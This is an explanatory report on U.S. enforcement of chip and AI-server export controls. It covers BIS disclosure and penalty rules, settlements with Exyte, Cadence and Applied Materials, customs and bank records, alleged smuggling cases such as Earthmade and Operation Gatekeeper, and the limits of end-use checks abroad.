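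### What to do after finding a violation

The server maker from the example now has three options. Whichever it chooses, General Prohibition Ten requires it to stop supporting the ten servers. Staying silent is therefore harder for a server maker than for many other companies, because large customers expect spare parts and technical help for years.

A company can report its own violations to BIS, which revised the reporting procedure and its penalty guidelines in September 2024 (BIS, 2024). For a minor or technical violation, the company can send a short account. For a significant one, it sends an initial notification, then investigates fully and submits a report, normally within 180 days. The report gives BIS the customer's name, shipping records and emails, which might otherwise have taken years to collect. The other companies in the transaction then have reason to worry that BIS will find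 out what they knew.

A company can also report to the Justice Department's National Security Division, which handles criminal export cases, if its review suggests that someone acted willfully, for example by writing a false destination on the paperwork. Under the department's policy, a company that reports promptly, cooperates fully and corrects the problem can generally expect to avoid prosecution unless there are aggravating circumstances. A report sent only to BIS may not qualify, so lawyers often recommend reporting to both agencies on the same day when the facts look criminal. The policy protects the company, but its employees can still face charges.

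A company that finds a violation can also stay silent, and may well prefer to if it considers only the fine. If a fine is certain once BIS learns of the violation, and disclosure halves it, reporting costs less only when the chance of being caught exceeds 50 percent. Few companies would estimate the chance that high for one shipment.

Two things lower that threshold. First, many disclosures end in a warning letter or no action, so the expected fine after reporting is much less than half the fine for a violation BIS discovers itself. If BIS fined one in five companies that reported similar violations, a figure assumed here for illustration, reporting would reduce a company's expected fine whenever the chance of discovery exceeded 10 percent. Second, a concealed violation can also lead to a criminal case or a denial order, and anyone in the company who knows about it can report it, perhaps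 for an award if Congress creates one.

To discourage companies from staying silent, BIS also treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor when it sets penalties. Under its guidelines, this applies when a firm "uncovers a significant apparent violation", so it does not cover minor violations or ones the company never noticed. It also does not make disclosure a legal duty.

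A company gains little by not looking for violations, since BIS can treat a failure to follow up on warning signs as recklessness, which is another aggravating factor. It is unclear whether deliberate non-disclosure can itself make a case egregious or only raise the penalty afterwards. The guidelines list Factor D among the factors that weigh most in deciding whether a case is egregious, but describe it there as the company's individual characteristics. Factor D is now deliberate non-disclosure, and the mismatch apparently arose because BIS renumbered the factors without updating this reference.

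### Exyte, Cadence and Applied Materials

These three settlements, announced between July 2025 and February 2026, show how BIS applies the guidelines. They concerned components for a chip factory, chip-design software and hardware, and chipmaking machines, rather than AI chips.

Exyte is a German company that designs and builds factories. In 2021 and 2022, its Shanghai subsidiary arranged for suppliers in China to deliver 884 flowmeters, pressure transmitters and other parts, worth about $2.85 million, to a Beijing plant of SMIC, China's largest chip foundry. Although the parts had few restrictions of their own and stayed within China, the deliveries needed U.S. licenses because SMIC was on the Entity List.

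According to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, the subsidiary knew who the customer was but did not realize that U.S. rules covered sales within China. BIS blamed an inadequate compliance program. Exyte discovered the transfers itself, investigated them and disclosed them. In January 2026 BIS announced a penalty of $1.5 million for 13 violations, slightly more than half the value of the goods. BIS did not publish its calculation, but the amount would fit a disclosed, non-egregious case with a small increase for the weak program. Camille Edwards, a trade lawyer, compares the penalty with a statutory maximum of more than $5 million and attributes part of the difference to the disclosure (Edwards (2026), in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*).

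Cadence also found its own problem, but it received no credit for self-disclosure. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold or lent about $45.3 million of chip-design tools to Central South CAD Center, the alias of the listed military university. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* describes in unusual detail the warning signs available to people in the company. The customer's recorded address did not exist, but it closely resembled one on the university's campus. Technicians installed equipment at the university, and one called the site a "military based campus". In 2015 an employee advised colleagues to be careful about which name they used because the subject was "too sensitive".

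Finance staff in the United States also had doubts. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that he or she had found almost nothing about the customer in English or Chinese, and that Cadence had never had the customer's financial information in nine years of credit reviews. An executive suggested relying on the customer's payment record, and exports worth $15.6 million followed. During these years Cadence's compliance staff also asked customers for written assurances, including one from this customer in January 2019.

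Cadence's U.S. lawyers discovered the link in September 2020, after a rule change led them to check more closely. Phytium, an associated chip designer whose staff overlapped with the customer's, later received some of the same software and technology. BIS later obtained records by subpoena. According to Fenwick's *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities*, Cadence received no self-disclosure credit in the criminal case, and it received only partial cooperation credit because it had not proactively collected messages from employees in China or arranged interviews with them. Chinese law restricts what companies there may give foreign investigators, so other chip companies with offices in China could face the same difficulty.

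BIS set the civil penalty at $95.3 million, just over twice the value of the main transactions. It suspended half until Cadence paid the criminal penalty, and that payment would then count toward the civil one. The total for the criminal and civil cases was more than $140.6 million, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025).

On September 25, 2020, BIS informed Applied Materials by letter that it needed licenses to supply SMIC. The next day a managing director told staff to go into "hyper drive" on a plan to finish machines for SMIC in South Korea. The company partly built ion implanters, which embed charged particles in silicon wafers, in Massachusetts, then completed and tested them in Korea and shipped them to SMIC. At the same time, it was applying for licenses to ship the same kind of equipment directly from Massachusetts, and it feared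 that SMIC would turn to foreign suppliers if BIS took too long.

Applied Materials' trade compliance group turned its mistaken test for foreign-made goods into a checklist, and staff manually overrode the system's block on SMIC shipments when a machine met the criteria. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes 56 violations, two of them attempts. The penalty is $252,500,300, exactly twice the equipment's value of $126,250,150. The company must also complete two compliance audits, and BIS can activate a suspended three-year denial order if the company fails to pay or to deliver the audits.

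BIS (2026) said its Boston field office and Homeland Security Investigations investigated the case, and did not mention a self-disclosure. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to misunderstanding the regulations, and reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed related investigations without action. The case illustrates how a company that makes an honest legal mistake can avoid criminal prosecution but still pay the largest civil penalty available.

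Bosch, which disclosed its own sales to Huawei, is a useful comparison.

| Company | Value of the goods | Self-disclosure credit | Civil penalty | Penalty compared with value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte | $2.85 million | Yes | $1.5 million | 0.53 times |
| Bosch | About $72 million | Yes | About $36 million | 0.5 times |
| Cadence | $45.3 million | No | $95.3 million | 2.1 times |
| Applied Materials | $126.3 million | None announced | $252.5 million | 2 times |

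Companies that disclosed violations paid about a quarter as much, relative to the value of the goods, as those that did not. Disclosure probably explains only half of that gap. BIS would have had grounds to call the Cadence and Applied Materials cases egregious even if the companies had disclosed them, because Cadence's employees had years of warning signs and BIS had written to Applied Materials specifically about the customer involved. Under the guidelines, their base penalties would then have been at most about half as large.

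The compliance programs did little to protect the companies that paid the largest penalties. Applied Materials had obtained or applied for more than 1,100 BIS licenses, and its own compliance staff made the mistake. A program seems to lower a penalty mainly when the company uses it to find a violation and then reports that violation.

Troutman, a law firm, argues that BIS will fine even companies that disclose violations if the case involves a priority such as semiconductors or the Entity List, and that tougher treatment could lead more companies to resolve violations internally instead of reporting them. The concern is reasonable. Exyte found 13 small, accidental transfers and was fined $1.5 million, which discourages other companies from coming forward, even if the alternative could have been worse for Exyte. BIS would make disclosure more attractive by publishing more about the disclosures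 that end without a fine.

### Whether BIS acts without proof of knowledge

A compliance manager might object that these risks are remote because BIS rarely pursues a company unless it can prove that someone knew. The warning letters partly support this. BIS says it frequently closes cases involving good-faith mistakes without a penalty, and most of the charges against Cadence depended on what its employees had reason to know.

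But recent cases contradict the objection in its general form. BIS charged all 56 of Applied Materials' violations under provisions that require no proof of knowledge, and accepted in writing that the company had misunderstood the law. In June 2026 it charged Bosch with 109 violations under the same basic provision, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026). Three of the 61 charges against Cadence also required no proof of knowledge. They concerned gaps in Cadence's systems that still let former customers, including Huawei, download software after they were added to the Entity List.

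Small companies are penalized too. Coastal PVA Technology, a California maker of brushes used in chip production, had no formal export compliance procedures, and a senior executive told BIS that the company did not know it needed licenses to sell to SMIC. It still agreed to pay more than $1.5 million, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks.

In most of these cases, though, the company knew who its customer was and got the law wrong. A chip seller deceived by a front company may understand the law but have no idea that the servers are going to China, and for such sellers the objection is largely right.

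Since June 2024, BIS has put some addresses on the Entity List without naming a company, to catch shell companies that change their names but keep the same premises. An affiliate of Teledyne FLIR, a maker of thermal cameras, shipped to a listed address eight times in 2024 without a license. Its $1 million settlement with BIS in February 2026 covered those shipments and another affiliate's failure to keep records that a license required. A seller of AI servers could break the rules in the same ways, by screening names but not addresses or by neglecting the conditions on an H200 license.

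Penalties could be far larger for AI hardware. The parts in the Exyte case cost a few thousand dollars each on average, while a seller liable for $1 billion of diverted servers would face a civil maximum of $2 billion. One lawyer told Kharon that large penalties reflect a belief that big companies ignore small fines. Applied Materials' $252.5 million penalty was about 1 percent of its annual revenue and roughly equal to two years of the ion implanter sales to SMIC that it had been trying to protect.

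Applied Materials' mistake has a parallel in cloud computing, where BIS now treats some past rentals as unlicensed exports. Like Applied Materials, a cloud supplier cannot escape a penalty through good faith alone, but it would have a much better argument. Under the guidelines, BIS considers whether a company had prior notice that its conduct was unlawful, and BIS had earlier come close to advising cloud companies that such rentals were lawful.

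## Customs filings, trade statistics and bank reports

A company that doesn't disclose an illegal shipment has often already described it to the government in an export filing. Exporters must file an electronic record of most high-value goods leaving the United States, and banks must report payments that look suspicious. Investigators can compare both with trade statistics and the seller's own papers. But exporters can file false information, and their filings rarely show where a server goes after the first foreign airport.

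### The export filing

The filing, known as Electronic Export Information, goes into a government database called the Automated Export System. Exporters must submit one for any shipment that needs a license, and for most other goods worth more than $2,500 under a single customs code. According to BIS's *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities*, the U.S. seller or an agent, often a freight forwarder, files it; whoever files must be in the United States at the time.

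The eCFR's *Electronic Export Information data elements* lists what the filer must report, including the seller, a ten-digit customs code, the port of departure, and the goods' description, quantity, weight and value. The filer also names the "ultimate consignee", the person or company abroad that receives the goods, and states whether it is a direct consumer, a government body, a reseller or something else. For AI chips and servers, the filer adds their entry on the control list and either the license number or a code showing that no license is required.

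Before November 2026, an accurate filing for an AI server bound for Malaysia would have listed both a restricted classification and the "no license required" code. BIS could in principle use such filings to count the servers and list the companies receiving them.

The Census Bureau compiles trade statistics from customs filings, and BIS uses the filings to enforce export controls. The law otherwise keeps the filings confidential, so outside researchers see national totals but not the names of the companies involved.

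A false statement in a filing can violate the EAR. The person who transmits the filing is responsible for its accuracy unless they can show that they reasonably relied on information from others. This defense may protect a forwarder who copies a customer's false address in good faith, but not the customer who invented it.

Sometimes the foreign buyer hires the forwarder, which is called a routed export. In these exports, the American seller supplies the customs code and the buyer's agent supplies the consignee and destination, according to the eCFR's *Party Responsibilities for Data Elements in Routed Export Transactions*. This gives a buyer who intends to divert the goods more influence over the consignee and destination, the most important part of the filing.

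### How officials choose shipments to stop

Exporters of AI chips generally have to submit a customs filing before the goods leave. For air cargo, the deadline can be as late as two hours before departure, which leaves officials little time to look into an unfamiliar company. U.S. Customs and Border Protection therefore uses software to compare filings with watchlists and risk rules. Its officers and BIS agents can open a shipment, question the exporter or hold the goods.

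Since January 2022, the filing system has also warned filers when the export rules prohibit the combination of classification and destination they enter, according to International Trade Insights. The warning catches honest mistakes but has no effect on someone who enters a false classification or destination.

Under the filing rules, exporters should take special care before naming any of eight places as the final destination, because American goods often pass through them. The list includes Singapore, Hong Kong, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but not Malaysia, which appears in the allegations against ALX, Janford and, more recently, the California reseller Earthmade Computer.

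In the ALX case, investigators reviewed export and business records and identified at least 20 shipments to shipping and forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025). Officials could look for diversion by searching filings for forwarders named as the final recipients of AI chips. But a search by chip classification would have missed ALX's chips, which were allegedly misdeclared. Officials would have needed to search by recipient or notice that the declared goods were unusually expensive.

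### Where the American record ends

The rules require exporters to report only what they know. If a foreign distributor buys servers for stock and the exporter does not know who will use them, the exporter names the distributor as the ultimate consignee. An exporter that does not know the final country gives the last country it knows of. A truthful filing can therefore name a reseller in Kuala Lumpur and contain no information about the user. The filing is false if the exporter knows that the goods are going on to China, because the exporter must then give China as the destination.

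A later shipment from one foreign country to another produces no U.S. filing. BIS tells re-exporters and companies shipping from abroad that they can skip the filing steps, although license requirements still apply to them. If a reseller sends servers from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, the customs records are in Malaysia and China, so U.S. investigators have to get them from a foreign government or from someone involved in the deal.

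Servers assembled and sold in Asia may never appear in U.S. export data. In 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over alleged exports of AI servers to China. They allege that some of the defendants set up a company in Japan that helped transfer eight servers, and that an attempt to transfer another 56 failed, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*. These allegations have not been tested in court. A shipment from Taiwan to Japan needs no U.S. export filing, so only Taiwanese or Japanese records could have revealed it.

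The Super Micro case is different because the servers were assembled in the United States. According to Kovar (2026), *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, prosecutors allege that the defendants shipped the servers via Taiwan to another company and that they were repackaged before going to China. U.S. filings should include the shipment to Taiwan, but they would not cover the alleged repackaging abroad. Super Micro's cofounder has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*.

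### Comparing trade statistics

Researchers who cannot see individual filings can compare what two countries report about the same trade. If the United States records more servers going to Malaysia than Malaysia records arriving, some of the servers may have gone elsewhere.

Customs codes make AI servers hard to identify in trade statistics. Countries share the first six digits of a code and add their own digits. The six-digit code for most servers, 8471.50, also covers an ordinary desktop computer sold without a screen and keyboard. A researcher can calculate the average value per machine, but that average can hide a few AI servers among thousands of cheap computers.

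The following comparison uses invented figures for one year.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| U.S. statistics show servers exported to Malaysia | $500 million |
| The same servers after adding 2 percent for freight and insurance | $510 million |
| Malaysian statistics show servers imported from the United States | $380 million |
| Gap | $130 million |
| Servers that left in December and arrived in January | $30 million |
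| Servers that Malaysian customs recorded as computer parts | $40 million |
| Still unexplained | $60 million |

The second step is necessary because U.S. exporters report the value at the American port, while most countries include transport costs in the value of imports. The researcher would normally have to estimate how much the two explanations near the bottom account for, so the final $60 million is quite uncertain.

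Some of that remainder could also be innocent, because Malaysia does not count goods as imports if they only pass through one of its ports, perhaps on the way to a lawful buyer in Thailand. The remainder could include diverted servers too. At $282,000 each, the price in the Earthmade case, $60 million would buy about 210 servers. But if a reseller cleared servers through Malaysian customs and shipped them to China three months later, they would not be in this gap. They should appear in Malaysia's exports to China if the reseller declared them correctly.

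Company accounts can produce an even larger false alarm. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed about $23.7 billion of revenue, or 18 percent, to customers billed in Singapore, but said that shipments there made up less than 2 percent of revenue, or at most $2.6 billion. Someone who assumed that the chips went where the invoices went would conclude that at least $21 billion of hardware was missing. Nvidia says that customers use Singapore to centralize their invoicing while the products almost always go elsewhere. This practice is common among multinational companies and explains the gap without any diversion. The accounts cannot rule out diversion, however, because they do not track the chips after delivery.

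Commercial shipment databases contain more detail than national statistics, which don't include company names or model numbers. Their operators buy or collect customs and shipping records from various countries, and some entries give the buyer, the seller and a description of the goods. In October 2024 Bloomberg used such records to report that an Indian drug company had sent more than 1,100 high-end Dell servers to Russia. India's foreign ministry called the report incorrect and misleading.

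The databases have large gaps. In the United States, companies can obtain many details from ship manifests, but a federal appeals court held in 2020 that customs officials did not have to release aircraft manifests. This is a serious limitation because expensive servers often travel by air. Some countries publish no shipment records, and any record may contain a false description. The databases are therefore more useful for identifying companies to investigate than for proving what a shipment contained.

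### What banks can report

Banks can see who paid whom but usually not which goods were shipped. A U.S. bank generally has to file a suspicious activity report when it suspects that a payment of $5,000 or more involves crime or has no apparent lawful purpose. The report goes to the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which makes it available to investigators. The bank may not tell the customer about the report. It normally has 30 days to file after noticing the problem, so the goods may have left the country by the time investigators read the report.

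BIS and FinCEN issued a joint alert in June 2022 asking banks to look for Russian and Belarusian attempts to evade export controls, and added to it in May 2023. In November 2023 they extended the request to the rest of the world. They also gave banks a standard search term to include in reports about export controls, so that investigators could find them among the millions of reports FinCEN receives. FinCEN reviewed 333 reports about suspected Russian evasion from roughly the first year after the original alert, covering nearly $1 billion of suspicious activity. It is harder to judge how much banks report about AI chips, since a small company buying computer equipment can look ordinary.

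A payment often becomes suspicious only when someone compares it with the shipping papers. In the ALX case, prosecutors say, the money came from Hong Kong and China, not from the forwarders named as recipients. The Janford defendants allegedly received nearly $4 million from China for chips supposedly bound for Malaysia and Thailand. Morrison Foerster advises banks to look for such mismatches, and for new companies that start making large cross-border payments soon after an export rule changes.

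A bank that financed the purchase would have invoices and shipping documents to check, but one that only transferred the money might have nothing more than two names and an amount.

The most important payment may be visible only to banks outside the United States. If a Chinese buyer pays a Malaysian broker through an Asian bank, and the broker then pays an American reseller, the reseller's bank sees only the payment from Malaysia. Suspicious activity reports are secret, and prosecutors do not cite them in public charges, so the public can see that bank records support a case but not whether a bank's report started it.

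### The Earthmade indictment

Agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a technology company in the City of Industry, California, on October 1, 2026, two days after a grand jury indicted him. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought restricted servers from U.S. manufacturers, gave the manufacturers false papers about the users and destinations, and sent the servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

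Lui pleaded not guilty on October 5, according to *涉走私逾3億元AI產品去中國 華男不認罪 家屬痛哭* in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. The judge granted him bail of about $1.5 million, secured by three properties, and barred him from opening new bank accounts or transferring more than $10,000 without permission.

Prosecutors allege that in January 2024 Lui emailed a conspirator that a Malaysian transshipment company wanted to buy 70 servers containing restricted chips. He attached a compliance form indicating that the company knew about the U.S. restrictions. They say he ordered 27 servers from a U.S. manufacturer later that month for about $7,614,000, which went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* identifies the chips as Nvidia H100s.

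According to the indictment, a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official in March 2024 that all 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. The table draws on the prosecutors' account, as reproduced in Townhall's *San Gabriel Valley Tech Executive Arrested on Charges of Smuggling $300 Million* (2026). The last column is an inference about who would normally have had each record at the time.

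| Record | What it allegedly contained | Who probably had it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance form, January | The Malaysian buyer's acknowledgment of U.S. export law | Lui and his contacts |
| Purchase order, January | 27 servers for about $7.6 million | Earthmade and the manufacturer |
| Packing list | 27 servers with controlled chips, bound for Kuala Lumpur | The forwarder, and customs officials if they asked |
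| Email, March | The servers' transfer to a buyer in China | The sender and a Malaysian official |
| Payments, January to October | More than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies | Earthmade's bank |

Only the email mentions a buyer in China. The packing list appears to have been accurate about the hardware and its first destination, so an official who opened the boxes in Los Angeles would have found what the list described. The alleged lie was about what would happen to the hardware after it reached that destination.

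The payments were also less revealing than those in the ALX case, because the money came from the same country the servers went to. It is still odd that shipping companies paid for the servers, since forwarders normally charge to move other people's goods. At the price of the January order, $176 million would have bought more than 600 servers. A bank employee who knew what the two companies did could have asked why they were buying computers on that scale.

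Some of the allegations go beyond the evidence from the transaction. An FBI official said that Lui sold technology to the Chinese government, but the email referred only to "a China-based buyer". Prosecutors would need more evidence to show who used the servers.

It is also unclear which of these records, if any, made investigators suspicious. They all existed in 2024, more than 18 months before the arrest. Prosecutors do not explain how they obtained the email, or whether the Malaysian official told anyone. Lui's lawyer told the court that Lui had known since 2025 that an associate in New York was under investigation, and that he had expected to be drawn in. If that is right, agents may have reached Earthmade through the associate and then collected the bank records and emails. Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China* reports that Nvidia said its work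 with law enforcement had led to prosecutions, but Nvidia did not claim to have reported Lui.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The Gatekeeper case involved false descriptions of the goods as well as false destinations. The defendant who pleaded guilty, Alan Hao Hsu, used his Houston company, Hao Global, to order chips from the computer maker Lenovo. In October 2024 he bought 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. According to The Wire China, a courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong with little difficulty.

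Lenovo's records would have shown a domestic sale. The company said that Hsu had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and that it had cooperated fully with the authorities. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

Hsu's next order was easier to trace. On January 15, 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, wired Hao Global $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 more baseboards. This time he claimed that the user was an AI company in Thailand. A bank could have noticed that the money passed straight through Hsu's company, but it would have needed Lenovo's paperwork to see that the supposed user and the payer were in different places. In February, BIS agents detained the first part of this order in Atlanta as Hsu tried to export it.

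Prosecutors allege that the network then moved its operations to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with the name of a fake brand, "Sandkyan". Export papers classified the chips as generic computer parts, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Investigators found five shipments to these warehouses. They say the relabeled goods went to Canada as "adapters" and probably on to China.

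Calling a baseboard an adapter can get it past a search for AI chips, but the filing also includes a value and a weight. Hsu paid Lenovo an average of $180,000 for each board in the first order, so an exporter would have to understate the price too or declare a value far too high for an adapter. Customs officers can also open the box and check the hardware against the label.

Officials stopped one shipment at the airport but did not uncover the warehouse operation until May 2025, when agents "received information" about chips in New Jersey bound for China. The public account does not identify the source or explain why agents chose the Atlanta shipment in February. They may have acted on its export filing or already been watching Hsu.

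An undercover agent visited the New Jersey warehouse two days after the tip, and BIS then removed the chips. The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken them, and someone connected with Fortune Global offered $1 million to get them back. Investigators watched on camera as a team inspected the boxes and compared the relabeled chips with photographs of the originals. On May 28, BIS detained the goods again when trucks arrived to collect them.

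The criminal complaints also cite group chats in which participants discussed the relabeling and the attempt to recover the chips. Prosecutors traced more than $50 million in wire transfers from China to Hsu and his company. The charges do not indicate whether any bank reported those transfers before the Atlanta detention. Hsu's two co-defendants, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty.

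## Government inspections abroad

An exporter's customs filing gives the address where a server is supposed to go, but U.S. officials have to visit to find out whether it got there. They conduct two kinds of end-use checks. In a pre-license check, an official visits the buyer before BIS decides on a license application, to see whether the buyer is genuine. In a post-shipment verification, an official looks for the goods after delivery.

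BIS does far more checks after delivery than before licensing. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before a license decision. It processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, so it made a pre-license check for fewer than one in 500. Until November 2026, most AI servers bound for Malaysia or Singapore needed no license. With no application to prompt an earlier check, BIS could check on them only after delivery, and only if someone had noticed the shipment.

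### From the shipping record to the visit

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes in detail how checks work. It examined checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, so its figures don't describe AI chips, but the stages of a check are the same.

A BIS analyst first picks a delivery to check, using shipping records, license records and intelligence reports. The auditors interviewed the eight analysts who had chosen the Russia-related checks and found that they relied on spreadsheets and manual searches of millions of records. One looked back 12 months and another as far as five years. That difference would matter a lot for AI servers, because a buyer can resell them within weeks.

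BIS officers have no power to enter buildings abroad, so BIS needs the host country's cooperation. The analyst notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer arranges a date with help from the U.S. embassy. The notice gives operators time to find their paperwork, but it also lets dishonest ones prepare for the visit.

A host government can also delay a visit. Lawmakers raised this concern about China at a hearing in February 2026, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. David Peters, the head of export enforcement, said he had "not yet seen evidence" of China blocking requests for extended periods, but agreed that a year's delay would be unreasonable.

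Before the visit, the analyst tries to obtain the export filing, the invoice, the air waybill and photographs or a technical description of the goods. The officer compares these with what is on site. For an AI server, the most useful check is matching the serial numbers of the machine and, ideally, the chips inside it against the manufacturer's records. An officer who only counts servers could mistake another customer's for the missing ones.

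An officer inspecting a large data center would probably have to check a sample of the servers. Suppose an operator bought 1,000 servers and secretly sold 100 of them. If the officer picked 30 serial numbers at random and asked to see those machines, the chance of finding that at least one was missing would be about 96 percent. If the operator had sold only 10, the chance would fall to about 26 percent. Both figures assume that the officer chooses the machines, since a sample chosen by the operator would prove very little.

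Afterwards the officer recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor in the United States makes the final decision.

| Rating | What it means | Russia and Belarus checks, fiscal 2022 and 2023 | What BIS staff should do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The goods are there and the use complies with the rules | 544 | Nothing further |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of diversion or another violation | 38 | Add the parties to an internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
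| Unverified | The officer could not finish the check, find the company or establish where the goods are | 94 | Add the parties to the watch list and consider the public Unverified List |

About a fifth of these checks had unfavorable results, which BIS cited as proof that the checks work. They do catch suspicious buyers, but the figure doesn't measure how common diversion is, because analysts pick deliveries that already look risky.

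### What follows a failed or blocked check

The Unverified List names foreign companies whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm through a check. Sellers can still deal with these companies, but cannot use license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain goods without applying for a license. Before shipping goods that need no license, the seller must get a signed statement in which the buyer promises, among other things, to cooperate with a check.

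The Entity List is much harsher than the Unverified List. Under a policy that BIS announced in October 2022, a foreign government has 60 days to allow a requested check before BIS starts to put the company on the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List. The company may suffer for its government's refusal, so it has a reason to lobby for the check. BIS can also add a company directly to the Entity List. In October 2024 it added 26 companies and people, some for evading end-use checks, as Export Compliance Daily reported.

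BIS often did not apply these penalties. The auditors reviewed all 94 unverified checks and found that BIS had never added 15 of the parties to its internal watch list. It added another 19 only after the auditors asked, and in one case the delay was 706 days. BIS put none of the parties from the 2022 checks on the Unverified List, and it listed the parties from only 8 of the 65 checks in 2023. One officer found that a company supposedly receiving goods in Hong Kong had no premises there and recommended it for the list, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors blamed staff turnover.

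When a buyer needs no license, the missed nominations to the Unverified List are more serious than the missed watch list entries. BIS uses the internal watch list to flag parties to license applications, so an entry there would not have stopped an unlicensed shipment of AI servers to Malaysia before November 2026. Sellers can see the Unverified List and would find the buyer's name when they screened the order.

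BIS objected to parts of the audit, particularly its comparison of BIS checks with all U.S. exports, most of which BIS doesn't regulate. That objection is fair, but it doesn't explain the neglected follow-up. BIS accepted four of the six recommendations, including one to make supervisors confirm that staff have completed the follow-up. It rejected a call to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would encourage rushed visits.

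### The ALX check in Singapore

According to the complaint against ALX Solutions, the California company whose payments and export papers did not match, a U.S. export control officer in Singapore could not confirm that chips had arrived there, and the customer ALX had named did not exist at the listed address.

By BIS's definitions, that result would normally count as unverified rather than unfavorable. It showed that the declared customer was probably false, but not that the chips were in China. The evidence for the alleged shipments to China includes the payments from Hong Kong and China and messages on the defendants' phones about sending chips to China through Malaysia, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint*. Agents seized the phones in a search of the office shortly before the August 2025 arrests.

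In January 2026 a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*). In June a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for the same kind of conspiracy (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The place and amount fit the ALX case, but that alone does not establish that it is the same one.

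### How many sites the officers can visit

Export control officers, whom BIS stations at U.S. embassies and consulates, carried out about 88 percent of the checks in fiscal 2025. BIS told the auditors that in 2022 and 2023 it had 11 officers and one analyst in ten locations, plus two agents who traveled from the United States to countries outside the officers' areas. At the February 2026 hearing, Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove still put the number of officers at 11.

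Critics often add that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That is plausible, since 11 officers in ten locations would leave most posts with one. But the number of officials abroad has since grown. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). A year earlier, he had planned to increase the number from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

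The often-quoted budget of $191 million is also out of date. It was roughly BIS's total funding for fiscal 2025, and Peters (2026) put the share for export enforcement at $87 million. The table lists both figures alongside later ones from Kessler and from Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of BIS | About $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
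| Export enforcement | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | Not stated | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 11 or 12 | 25 | 65 |

Mondaq puts the enforcement request lower, at about $255 million, and reports that BIS wants nearly 290 more agents, who would investigate cases rather than inspect buyers abroad. Money may not be the only constraint. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal 2013 and 2024, and recommended that the Commerce Department start long-term workforce planning.

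The 12 officers made about 1,620 of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, or about 135 each, which is two to three a week. At the same pace, 25 officers could make almost 3,400 visits a year, spread across all kinds of controlled products worldwide.

BIS does not publish how many of its checks involve AI chips, or how many foreign sites hold such chips, so the following comparison uses an invented total of 300 sites in Southeast Asia. It assumes that each officer makes 135 checks a year, half of them on AI hardware.

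| Officers in the region | AI site visits per year | Average time between visits to the same site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 68 | Almost four and a half years |
| 5 | About 338 | Almost 11 months |
| 10 | 675 | A little over five months |

Quarterly visits to every site would take 18 officers, nearly three-quarters of the 25 BIS now has worldwide. That estimate is probably too low, since checking serial numbers in a data center takes longer than finding a single machine tool in a workshop. But BIS would not need to visit every site equally often, because an American cloud company's data center is a much lower priority than a two-year-old reseller with a large order.

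BIS may also need to visit more sites in China. The administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. At eight chips per server, that would be more than 110,000 servers, although the approved chips may not all have shipped.

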